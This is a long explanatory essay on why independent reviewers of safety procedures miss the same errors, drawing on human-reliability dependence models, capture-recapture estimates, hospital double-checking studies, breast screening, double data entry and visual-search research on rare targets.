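It may seem odd that people who never talk to each other should fail together. Part of the reason is that some errors are harder to see than others, for everyone. Suppose that a set of drafts contains 100 errors:

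- 90 are plain, and each reviewer misses 5% of them.
- 10 are hard, and each reviewer misses 55% of them.

Each reviewer misses 4.5 plain errors and 5.5 hard ones on average, so the overall miss rate is 10%, as before. The reviewers work separately, and for any given error their chances of missing it are independent. On average, both miss about 0.2 plain errors and 3 hard ones, or 3.25 altogether, whereas the product rule would predict one error in 100.

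In general, the chance that both reviewers miss an error is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors. Here, the square is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0225. The product rule is correct only if the variance is zero, meaning every error is equally easy to miss. A misplaced "or" in a long sentence and a misspelt heading, for example, are not equally easy to miss.

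The calculation assumes that both reviewers find the same errors hard, but people with different backgrounds may not. An instrument engineer, for example, might immediately spot a threshold set above a monitor's range. If the errors that are hard for one reviewer are easy for the other, the two can together miss fewer errors than the product rule predicts.

Reviewers can also miss the same error because they rely on the same faulty source. Vogtle's first set of faulty thresholds came from a miscalculation, and everyone who checked the procedure only against that calculation would have missed the error, however carefully and separately they worked.

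### What a third reviewer adds

Many organisations respond to an escaped error by adding another reviewer. The next table shows how many of 100 drafting errors would escape one, two and three reviewers. The first five rows apply the handbook's formulas again at each review, with N set to 0.1. The last row uses the mixture of plain and hard errors.

| Assumption | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
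|---|---|---|---|
| Zero dependence | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Low dependence | 14.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Moderate dependence | 23 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| High dependence | 55 | 30 | 17 |
| Complete dependence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 plain errors and 10 hard ones | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The third reviewer removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors at zero dependence but less than half at high dependence, leaving 17 errors undetected. Three highly dependent reviewers therefore miss more errors than one independent reviewer.

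The handbook's rows probably overstate the third person's chance of catching an error that the first two missed. To keep the arithmetic simple, Swain and Guttmann assume that each person's result depends only on the person immediately before, though they admit that this is not entirely valid. An error that two people have missed is likely to be harder to spot than one that a single person has missed.

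The last row accounts for this. The first reviewer misses 10% of the errors, the second misses 33% of those that remain, and the third misses 52% of what is left after that. The reviewers are equally good, but the remaining errors are harder on average because earlier reviewers have caught most of the easy ones. When the third reviewer starts, more than nine in ten of the remaining errors are hard. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would miss 55% of what was left and catch less than one error per 100 original errors.

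Adding people can also make the calculated chance of failure far too low. Swain and Guttmann give an example of three tasks with error rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%. Multiplying the rates, which treats the tasks as independent, gives a chance of about 15 in a billion that all three will fail. With low dependence between the first two tasks and high dependence between the last two, the estimate rises to about 27 in a million, nearly 1,800 times as high. They call the first figure unbelievably low for most human activities, and they tell analysts to recheck the assumed level of dependence whenever a checked task seems almost certain to succeed.

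At least four groups at Vogtle missed the transposed thresholds. If each had independently missed one error in ten, the chance of all four missing this one would have been 1 in 10,000. Independence at that miss rate is therefore hard to believe. The groups' misses may have been dependent, or each group may have had a much higher miss rate, perhaps because it put in less effort knowing that others would also look.

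Before adding a third reviewer, an organisation should ask which errors the first two would both miss. A third person from the same department, with the same training and the same documents, will mostly find easy errors that the first two happened to overlook. Someone with different knowledge is more likely to catch the errors that are hard to spot, even if that person is a less accurate reviewer overall.

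### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

Two reviewers who work separately can use their results to estimate how many errors remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began using the method for inspections in 1992.

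Suppose one reviewer finds 8 errors in a document, the other finds 6, and 4 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 8, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all errors. If 6 errors are half of the total, the total is 12. Together they found 10 different errors (8 + 6 − 4), so an estimated 2 remain.

The estimated total number of errors is the product of the two reviewers' counts divided by the number of errors both found. If they find 8 and 6 errors, with 4 in common, the estimate is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The reviewers have to write their lists before they confer, and somebody then has to confirm that each reported error is real and decide which entries describe the same error.

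The estimate is unstable when the numbers are small. If the lists had shared 3 errors, the estimated total would have been 16, with 5 unfound. If they had shared 5, it would have been 9.6, with less than one unfound. Most changes to an emergency classification rule probably contain one error or none, which is too few for the method to work. An organisation could pool the results of many changes, or use the method on a large rewrite such as Cooper's reformatting.

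Dependence between the reviewers makes the estimate of remaining errors too low. When both tend to find the same errors, their lists overlap more, and the formula gives a lower estimate because a large overlap between independent reviewers would mean that each had found most of the errors.

In the mixture of plain and hard errors, the formula underestimates the number of remaining errors by a factor of about six. Each reviewer finds 90 of the 100 errors, and about 83 appear on both lists, which gives an estimated total of 97.3. Together the reviewers have found 96.75 errors, so the estimated number remaining is about 0.5, while the true number is 3.25.

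The result is worse if there are errors that neither reviewer can see. Suppose the document in the first example also contains six errors caused by a misunderstanding that both reviewers share. They would still find 8 and 6 errors, with 4 in common, so the estimate of remaining errors would still be 2. The actual number would be 8, and the two lists would contain no evidence of the other six.

Evaluations of the method on software found the same bias. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because real inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. They propose a correction based on experience from earlier inspections. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, as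 in a two-person review, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial.

The formula will instead overestimate the total number of errors if one reviewer concentrates on the numbers and the other on the wording, because their lists will hardly overlap. If the lists have no errors in common, the formula gives no answer, because it would have to divide by zero.

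When two reviewers read the whole text in the same way, the estimate of remaining errors works best as a rough minimum. An estimate of several errors is a good reason to review the document again. An estimate close to zero is much weaker evidence that the document is clean, because two reviewers with the same blind spot would get the same result.

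## Whether the reviewer knows the first person's answer

Two people are more likely to miss the same error if one of them has seen the other's answer. A check is independent if the second person reaches a result without knowing the first person's, and primed if they already know it. Priming increases the risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what we expect. A nurse who hears "five millilitres" before looking at a syringe is more likely to read five.

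Most of the research comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often checks a drug before a patient receives it. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, give the example of a nurse who works out a dose without knowing about any earlier calculation. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on drug errors, describes priming more broadly, to include any check in which two people work together or one suggests what the other should find.

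Neither description requires the two people to be apart. Callaway's independent verification separates them by distance, time and thought, but distance alone achieves little, because two engineers in different buildings are still doing a primed check if one has emailed the other the answer.

### One threshold, checked in three ways

Suppose a plant needs a new threshold for a radiation monitor on a vent. The plant declares an emergency when the release reaches 1,000,000 units a minute, and the vent carries 10,000 cubic metres of air a minute, so the threshold should be 100 units per cubic metre. The initiator takes the airflow from an out-of-date drawing, which gives 5,000 cubic metres a minute, and calculates a threshold of 200.

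A reviewer who receives the marked-up draft sees "200" before doing anything else, so the check is primed even if the reviewer works alone and has never spoken to the initiator. The marks also direct the reviewer's attention, which helps with the marked changes but makes it easier to miss any that the initiator forgot to mark.

Now suppose that the reviewer receives the initiator's inputs without the result, and recalculates. The reviewer divides 1,000,000 by 5,000, gets 200 and agrees. This independent calculation would have caught a mistake in the division, but the reviewer started from the initiator's airflow figure and so is less likely to notice if it is wrong. The agreement may even do harm, because two matching calculations look like strong evidence that the number is right.

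A reviewer who receives only the threshold's purpose and access to the plant's documents has to look up the airflow. If the reviewer finds the current drawing, they get 100, and the disagreement exposes the error. This checks both the inputs and the arithmetic independently, but it would still fail if the current drawing were wrong too.

A reviewer can therefore check some items independently and others already knowing the first person's answer. A reviewer who signs for an "independent check" should state which items they checked independently, because otherwise a manager can't tell which errors the check could have caught.

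Complete independence may be impossible. Koyama and colleagues point out in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) that a checker usually knows whose work it is and may trust an experienced colleague too much. They add that any priming can greatly reduce the chance of catching an error. For this they cite Swain and Guttmann's handbook, whose figures for dependence are largely expert judgement, so their claim about priming is not a separate measurement.

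### The hospital evidence

Koyama and colleagues searched for studies published up to October 2018 and found 13 that measured double-checking of drugs in hospitals. They rated only three as good quality and concluded that there was insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors. Six of the 13 measured only how often nurses carried out the check, and none measured harm to patients.

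Two of the good-quality studies compared errors with and without a double check. In a Finnish hospital, observers recorded 1,058 doses, and the odds of an error were 56% lower for double-checked doses. Koyama and colleagues list these checks as independent, but other researchers have noted that the paper did not define double-checking.

In one experiment with 43 pairs of nurses and a simulated patient, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Of the pairs told to double-check, 7 of 21 caught the wrong dose, compared with 2 of 22 single-check pairs. Every double-checking pair caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of single-check pairs. The dose result was not statistically significant, and the two groups handled different drugs, which might explain part of the difference. Independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones, but with so few pairs, this only modestly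 supports independent checking.

A trial on three Australian geriatric wards was much larger, with 129,234 doses. Nurses made 2.98 recorded errors per 1,000 doses when working alone and 2.12 when working in pairs. According to Alsulami and colleagues, single checking would have saved 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so the wards spent about 20 hours for each recorded error they avoided. The true time per avoided error was probably lower, because the trial relied partly on voluntary reports and must have missed some errors.

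Another Australian hospital moved from double to single checking and recorded nearly the same number of errors in each seven-month period. Alsulami and colleagues report five errors with double checking and four with single checking, while Koyama and colleagues report four and five. One of the reviews has apparently swapped the numbers. Two people extracted the data for the later review, so if the mistake is theirs, it was missed despite a double check.

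The best evidence on how nurses actually check doses comes from a study at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney, led by Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University and described in *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors* in Australian Pharmacist. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. They recorded a check as primed if the first nurse told the second nurse details at even one step. A researcher who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the doses with the patients' charts to find errors.

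| | Double check mandatory | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent checks | 36 | 7 |
| Primed checks | 3,296 | 409 |
| Incomplete or no double check | 231 | 1,161 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |

Only 43 of the 3,748 completed double checks, about 1%, were independent, although the hospital required independence, explained it at length and gave nurses a flow chart. That was too few to calculate a separate error rate, so the researchers combined them with the primed checks. The error rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing.

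Mandatory double checks made no detectable difference to errors. After adjusting for the nurse, the patient and the circumstances, the researchers estimated that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. When the check was optional, the odds were 29% lower for doses that nurses chose to double-check. A nurse who asks for an optional check may want to resolve a particular doubt. Nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't fully separate the two explanations.

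In reply to Koyama and colleagues, ISMP objected that studies like these provide little evidence about independent checks, since only three of the 13 studies in Koyama's review reported whether checks were independent or primed. The Sydney results strengthen the objection, because 99% of the double checks in that comparison were primed. Westbrook herself told Australian Pharmacist that pharmacists should keep following the advice to check independently until better evidence exists.

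ISMP overstates the evidence, though, when it claims that all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double checking. If Alsulami and colleagues report the numbers correctly for the hospital that switched, at least one of the seven did not find this.

The objection also doesn't help a manager much, because a hospital that orders independent checks may not get them. In Sydney, nurses almost always did primed checks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, 10 of which examined what affects whether nurses carry out the check. The obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, no available colleague and a belief that the dose was low-risk. They warn that a documented check may not have been independent.

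Going over the work together can fail even when both people pay attention to the right step. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising that it was wrong.

### Blind and sighted readers in breast screening

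Breast screening allows a more direct comparison, because some second readers see the first reader's decision and others do not. Each reader examines the same mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used records of 1,119,191 women from 43 screening centres in England, all of which sent disagreements between readers to arbitration. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second was more likely to recall her too if the second could see that decision. Cases where both readers agreed to recall did not go to arbitration.

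Blinding the second reader to the first reader's decision lowered the odds of recall by about 8%. Among the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when the second reader was not. The researchers saw no clear difference in the number of cancers found. As far as this study can show, knowing the first reader's decision led to unnecessary recalls more than to missed cancers.

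*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which blinded readers recalled more women and detected more cancers. The English recall rates moved in the opposite direction, possibly because arbitration let a third person reject a recall that only one reader wanted. UK reporting systems let the second reader look up the first reader's opinion, and European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding.

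Blind reading also shows how much a second person contributes. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancers being found. The second reader recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer, so screening with one reader would have missed 12% of the cancers that the two readers found. The other 530 women had further tests but did not have cancer. A false alarm in the review of a decision rule does much less harm, usually leading to a conversation and another look at the source documents.

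### Typing the data twice

Researchers copying data from paper into a computer face almost the same problem as someone copying thresholds into a procedure. In double entry, a person types the data a second time from the original sheets, and any mismatch between the versions reveals an error. The other common methods are comparing the screen with the sheet by eye and reading the data aloud, alone or with a partner.

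Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in the entries from 20 data sheets and randomly assigned 412 undergraduates to find them by one of four methods. Double entry was by far the most accurate, though slower than reading aloud alone. Reading aloud with a partner was often much less accurate than reading aloud alone. Double entry probably works better because the person has to produce the answer again, which makes it harder to approve an existing answer without checking it.

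The students who used double entry still made some mistakes, always by resolving a mismatch so that the two versions matched each other but not the original sheet. This sometimes introduced a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person.

The same could easily happen with the vent monitor. If the initiator has 200 and the reviewer has 100, the engineers may look for a reason to prefer one number, and they may settle on the more senior engineer's. A third person who goes back to the drawings is more likely to find out why the numbers differ.

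### When it helps to know what someone else found

Programmers reviewing code can usually read earlier reviewers' comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders*, tested whether reading these comments distracts reviewers from other faults. They gave 85 developers code with two bugs of one type and one of another. About half also saw a comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type.

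In one version of the code, the comment was about a missing value that would crash the program, in a place where reviewers rarely look for such faults. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second bug of that type, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. In the other version, the comment was about a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for, and it made no clear difference (10 of 22 compared with 8 of 25).

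The comments did not significantly reduce the number of developers who found the remaining bug. In the first version, however, 14 of 21 developers found it with the comment and 14 of 17 found it without, and a comparison of groups this small could easily miss a real reduction.

These comments from earlier reviewers differ from the priming in the hospital studies because they show the next reviewer what kind of fault to look for, whereas the initiator's draft supplies an answer to accept. A plant could, for example, tell reviewers that other plants have set thresholds above the range of their monitors, but withhold the proposed threshold until they have derived their own.

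Conversation can help too. In *Why are four eyes better than two*, Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) asked 16 Japanese students to proofread two passages alone and 16 pairs to proofread them together, sharing one booklet and discussing the errors. The passages contained 10 surface errors, such as missing or transposed characters, and 10 contextual errors, such as "went" changed to "did not go", which a reader could find only by following the meaning.

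| | Surface errors found, out of 10 | Contextual errors found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Two students in discussion | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The pairs found more than twice as many surface errors. Nihei and colleagues argue that people normally read for meaning and mentally correct small slips without noticing them, and that a partner's discoveries break this habit. Students working alone who took longer found more contextual errors but tended to find fewer surface errors, which fits this explanation.

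The experiment had no group of two people working separately, so we have to estimate their results. Two lone readers could have found at most 4.9 surface errors between them on average, even with no overlap, so discussion seems to have helped there. For contextual errors, though, two separate readers would have found about 6.2, well above the pairs' 4.4, if all ten errors were equally hard to find and the readers' misses were independent. The real number would be lower if both readers tended to find the same errors, but the pairs' gain over a single reader was not statistically significant.

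Nihei and colleagues also describe a 1993 experiment by Riefer, in which one person read aloud while a partner followed the text silently. These teams did no better than two people who read separately.

The errors that matter most in a decision rule are usually contextual, such as a missing "or potential loss" or an "and" that has become "or". The proofreading results therefore give little reason to replace separate reading with discussion when checking a rule's logic. Reviewers could do both by reading alone and writing down what they find before comparing notes. None of these experiments tested that order, but it would let each person contribute before hearing the other's view.

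### Checking a rule change blind

A common objection is that nobody can review a change to a procedure without seeing it, and this is true of the wording. A reviewer has to read a sentence to judge whether a tired operator would understand it, and has to know what the change is to judge whether it is wise.

Before reading the final text, a reviewer can make many of the decisions the initiator made before writing it. Numerical thresholds are the easiest to decide this way, as in the vent monitor example.

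A reviewer can also work out the logic without seeing the draft rule. For the three-barrier rule, the reviewer would use the bases document and the definitions of the emergency classes to write down the correct class for each of the 27 combinations of barrier states. Somebody else would then apply the draft rule to the same combinations. If the initiator had accidentally deleted "or potential loss" from the General Emergency line, the two lists would differ in three places, so the reviewer could catch the error without noticing that words were missing.

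Reviewers of longer rules need to select which cases to check, because even ten yes/no questions can have 1,024 sets of answers. A reviewer could choose pairs of cases that differ at only one decision point, such as a reading just below a threshold and one exactly on it. The reading exactly on the threshold would have exposed the changed symbol at Cooper.

The initiator's explanation also gives the reviewer an answer. A reviewer who reads "Layout change only" has been told that the meaning is the same, which is what the reviewer is supposed to check. With almost no extra effort, the reviewer can instead read the new page, write down what it requires, and only then open the explanation.

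Rederiving thresholds and classifications takes more work. Someone other than the initiator should assemble the source documents, or the initiator will choose the inputs for both people. The reviewer must be qualified and must not have helped with the draft. Such a person is hard to find in a small department or one as short of qualified people as Vogtle's was. Someone also has to resolve the disagreements, some of which will come from the reviewer's own mistakes.

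A plant can probably make time for independent checks more easily than a hospital can. The Sydney hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and each double check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, totaling about 133 hours of nursing time a day. A plant changes its classification rules far less often, so it can spend hours on a single threshold. ISMP recommends a few well-placed independent checks over many hurried ones. For a rule change, that could mean rederiving the changed decision points and reading the rest as usual.

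The hospital error rates don't apply to written rules. Nurses check within minutes, often amid interruptions, and much of the task is matching a label to a chart. A procedure reviewer may have days, and has to work out what a sentence would require in an accident that has never happened. A plant therefore can't use the Sydney finding, that mandatory double checks made no difference, to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss.

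The hospital evidence on compliance is more useful, because plant staff face a similar temptation to share the first person's answer with the reviewer. The Sydney nurses rarely made the effort to withhold information from a colleague standing beside them. At a plant, the usual process starts with giving the reviewer the finished draft, so unless someone changes the process, the reviewer sees the first person's answer before forming their own.

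Reviewers may skip the hardest part of a check first. Koyama and colleagues describe a study of 2,000 doses at a UK children's hospital, where nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time. They double-checked the dose calculation, the step most like rederiving a threshold, only 30% of the time. A plant that wants independent checks should therefore ask for the reviewer's own working, and show the reviewer the draft only after receiving that working.

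## Why reviewers look less carefully than authors expect

A second person may not look hard for mistakes even when the first person's answer is hidden. The author may expect the reviewer to weigh every line, but the reviewer knows that the author is careful, most drafts are right and a manager is waiting. Psychologists have measured how some of these circumstances affect people who check things. Their subjects mostly searched images or watched simulated machinery in a laboratory. None reviewed a safety procedure, so the experiments are better evidence of what makes people check less carefully than of how many errors a plant's reviewers miss.

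### Sharing a task

People often put less effort into a task when they do it as part of a team, which psychologists call social loafing. For example, they clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that loafing is worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the other person performs well, and when the contributions duplicate each other. A reviewer is meant to duplicate part of the initiator's work, and the initiator is usually competent. The reviewer's signature shows who did the review but not how well, so a careless review can look the same as a careful one until someone finds an error.

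Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, had earlier measured loafing in two experiments, published as *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants did several tasks at once, one of which was to monitor an automated process and cross-check its decisions. Some worked alone and others had a partner on the monitoring task. She told some of those with partners that only the team's performance would count, and told the rest to expect feedback on their own performance afterwards.

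People who worked with a partner and did not expect individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, the pair did no better than one person.

A 25% loss would not usually cancel the whole benefit of a second person. If someone working alone finds 60 failures in 100 and each loafing partner finds 45, the two partners will find about 70 between them, provided they miss failures independently. Cymek's pairs did not show such a gain, possibly because people working alone already found nearly everything, the partners neglected the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect the gain.

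Participants who expected individual feedback monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. Expecting feedback was enough, since they had not yet received any. This remedy would be hard to use in a plant, because nobody can tell reviewers how many errors they missed without knowing how many there were.

### Checking after someone else

The partners in those experiments worked at the same time, but a reviewer starts after the initiator has finished. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey studied this sequential arrangement in two experiments published in 2022. Participants again had three tasks. One was quality control at a simulated chemical plant, which they did either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors.

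In one experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's evaluations, and neither inspector loafed. In the other, the second inspector saw the evaluations of a highly reliable partner and checked less than people working alone, a reduction Cymek describes as very large. The second inspectors did not put the saved effort into the task that only they were responsible for. They also found fewer defects than people working alone, although the two inspectors together still found more.

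Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether the same thing happens when people have only one task. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. They had to move a small tool over each image to sharpen it, which let her record how much of the image they uncovered and for how long. Only 32 images contained an E, and some contained an F as a decoy.

In the first experiment, with 60 people, nobody saw a partner's marks. In the second, with 57, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed were their partner's but that Cymek had scripted. The scripted marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images, then omitted all nine remaining targets.

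| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: targets found, out of 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Marks visible: targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

With the marks hidden, the pairs showed no sign of loafing and had a large advantage over one person. Whether people worked in a pair or alone accounted for 57% of the variation in targets found, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 14% large.

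With the marks visible, the second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than the first inspectors. But the differences between the second inspectors and people working alone, in time and in targets found, were not statistically significant, so Cymek found no clear loafing in this experiment, even though the partner had seemed almost perfect.

She suggests that juggling three tasks made people more willing to rely on a partner in 2022. The experiments also differed in other ways. In 2022 the first inspector warned only that a product was faulty, so the second had to check every measurement to confirm it, whereas a mark on an image showed exactly where to look. The 2022 experiment with visible evaluations is still the closer match to a plant's review, because the reviewer there usually has other work to do, can see the initiator's answer and has good reason to trust it.

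Asking reviewers how hard they tried would probably not reveal the problem. In the second 2024 experiment, all three groups rated their effort at 5.9 out of 7 on average. When Cymek asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, the second inspectors gave lower ratings than the first (5.2 against 6.1), but the difference just missed statistical significance.

Only one of these studies used a document. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, gave people a routine error-checking task and varied their position in a chain of checkers. According to Cymek's summary, people spent less time on the document and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable checker, but not when they followed a less reliable one. Conte and Jacobs also found that accountability can increase accuracy and the time people spend. This supports making one named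 person answerable for each part of a review, such as the barrier rule or the radiation thresholds, rather than having two people sign for the whole document.

A partner's visible mistakes may keep the second person alert. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) asked people to look for cracks and other flaws in ultrasonic images of a copper component, after another inspector had marked the flaws they found. She told some people that this inspector was highly experienced, and expected this group to be less careful. They were not, perhaps because the inspector had found only 66% of the flaws and they could see that some had been missed. Bertović reports that this group performed better than the other, while Cymek's account of the same study says the two groups detected equally many flaws.

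Cymek suggests, without having tested it, that trainees should practise as second inspectors after a first inspector who is good but not perfect, so that they learn that their own check matters.

### Whether the initiator relies on the reviewer

Loafing could also affect the initiator, who may proofread less carefully or leave a doubtful threshold for the reviewer to sort out. *Redundancy and Reliability* argues on theoretical grounds that adding people to a system can make it less reliable, because each may leave the work to the others.

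How much more careless the initiator would have to become before review stopped helping depends on how many errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer misses one error in ten, review helps unless the initiator makes at least ten times as many errors as before. If the reviewer misses 55%, as in the example of high dependence in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, less than a doubling of the initiator's errors would cancel the benefit. If those errors doubled, the final text would contain 10% more errors than it would have without review.

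In several studies, people who knew that someone would check after them did not reduce their effort. Bertović found that first inspectors worked as hard as people working alone. Cymek and Manzey in 2022 and Cymek in 2024 also found no loafing by first inspectors. When the second inspector could see their marks, first inspectors spent about 17% longer on each image than people working alone, although this difference was not quite statistically significant. They may have taken more care because someone would see their mistakes.

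The people in these experiments were all inspecting something, though, not writing a rule. An initiator who has spent a week on a draft may be more tempted to leave the last reading to the reviewer than an inspector is to skip an image, but none of the experiments measured this.

The results also matter for arranging an independent check. If the reviewer never saw the initiator's work, the initiator might have less reason to be careful. The reviewer can avoid this problem by deriving the threshold first and then reading the draft, because the initiator still knows that a colleague will see any mistake.

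### Rare errors

Reviewers also get used to finding nothing. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people report whether a display contains a target, such as a T among many Ls. Prevalence is the proportion of displays that contain a target. *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015) describes the prevalence effect, in which people searching for rare targets miss more of them and are quicker to decide that there is nothing to find.

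*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in a tenth of displays or fewer. Errors in procedures may be much rarer, at roughly one item in 300 by Swain and Guttmann's estimate.

One explanation is that people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a target. It appeared in half the displays for one group and a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. The researchers observed mind wandering but did not control it, so the experiment can't prove that it caused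 the misses.

When people look for two kinds of target at once, they miss the rarer kind more often. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reproduced this result with a continuous search task. Wandering attention also can't easily explain this, because someone whose mind has wandered should miss both kinds. If reading a procedure works in a similar way, a reviewer who regularly finds spelling mistakes and wrong page references might stay alert to those and still miss a changed "or".

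Reading a rule for its meaning is a different task from looking for a letter, so the effect may not be the same size. According to *Errors in visual search*, people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a good chance of finding them. But people tend to miss the same faint targets repeatedly, and drawing attention to those targets works better than a second look. A deleted "or potential loss" is probably more like a faint target, since nothing on the page marks the gap.

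Several obvious remedies have failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists showing people which parts of a display they had not looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering. Filming did improve detection overall. The failure of the enforced wait suggests that a plant would gain little by making reviewers keep a draft for a minimum number of days.

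Adding a second searcher did not help in an experiment in which the two people worked together. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes experiments in which two people searched separately and the researchers combined their answers. These pairs found more of the rare targets, and in the search for weapons they also raised fewer false alarms. Cymek's pairs raised more false alarms than one person did, probably because she counted every mark that either partner made.

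### Planting errors on purpose

The most promising way to help people notice rare targets is to plant extra ones. In earlier research by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, this was the only one of seven measures that improved detection. They interrupted a long search for rare targets with a burst of displays in which targets were common, and told people after each answer whether they were right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

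Becker and colleagues tested a version that would be easier to use at work. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls. A tenth of the displays contained this target. In one part of the session, about half the students also got 50 extra displays, scattered among the real ones, that always contained a target. After each answer, a red circle showed where it was. The other students got a single burst like Wolfe's. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays, and neither method clearly worked better. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout.

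The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target planted in the extra displays. In the next experiment, people looked for both a T and an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in those displays. The benefit was greater for targets that appeared there more often. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked more readily at items resembling the planted targets but did not inspect more items overall, which suggests why the benefit was limited. A fourth experiment suggested that people did better because targets had come to seem more common, not because of the feedback itself.

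Airports already do something similar by projecting an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Once the screener spots it, the system displays a message that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results are too low must take more training. Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor staff, so their use of it is not evidence that it helps screeners find real weapons.

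A plant could introduce deliberate errors into procedure reviews by preparing decoy drafts. A coordinator would copy an approved rule, delete "or potential loss" or change an "and" to an "or", and send it to a reviewer along with genuine changes. This is safer than altering a real draft, because an error that the reviewer misses can't end up in the control room. Becker and colleagues' second experiment suggests that the deliberate errors should cover every kind that matters. If they were all wrong numbers, reviewers might get better at checking numbers but not at checking logic.

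The coordinator would also know exactly how many planted errors each reviewer had missed, and could give individual feedback. As with any planted errors, though, the measured miss rate would probably be lower than the rate for genuine drafts. Decoys would also take up reviewers' time, which a department with few qualified people might prefer to spend on rederiving real thresholds. None of these experiments tested planted errors in the review of a procedure.

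### Results that look right

People also check less when a result is what they expected. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on 1,065 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank, who had to analyse data from an imaginary trial of a teaching programme. In the data, 99 meant that a pupil's test score was missing. The accompanying notes explained this, but an applicant who overlooked the explanation would treat 99 as a real score.

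Before the analysis, the applicants read about six real trials in which similar programmes had helped pupils. Analysed correctly, their data showed that the programme had almost no effect. The researchers randomly varied whether the mistake made the programme appear to help, as the applicants expected, or to do harm. Each applicant then analysed a second set of data in which the mistake had the opposite effect.

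Ferman and Finamor conclude that people were 20% more likely to detect the error when it gave an unexpected result, but few people detected it in either case. Among the 805 applicants who had shown they could do the required analysis, 7.6% noticed the error when the result looked right. The unexpected result raised this by about 1.4 percentage points, so about 91% still missed the error.

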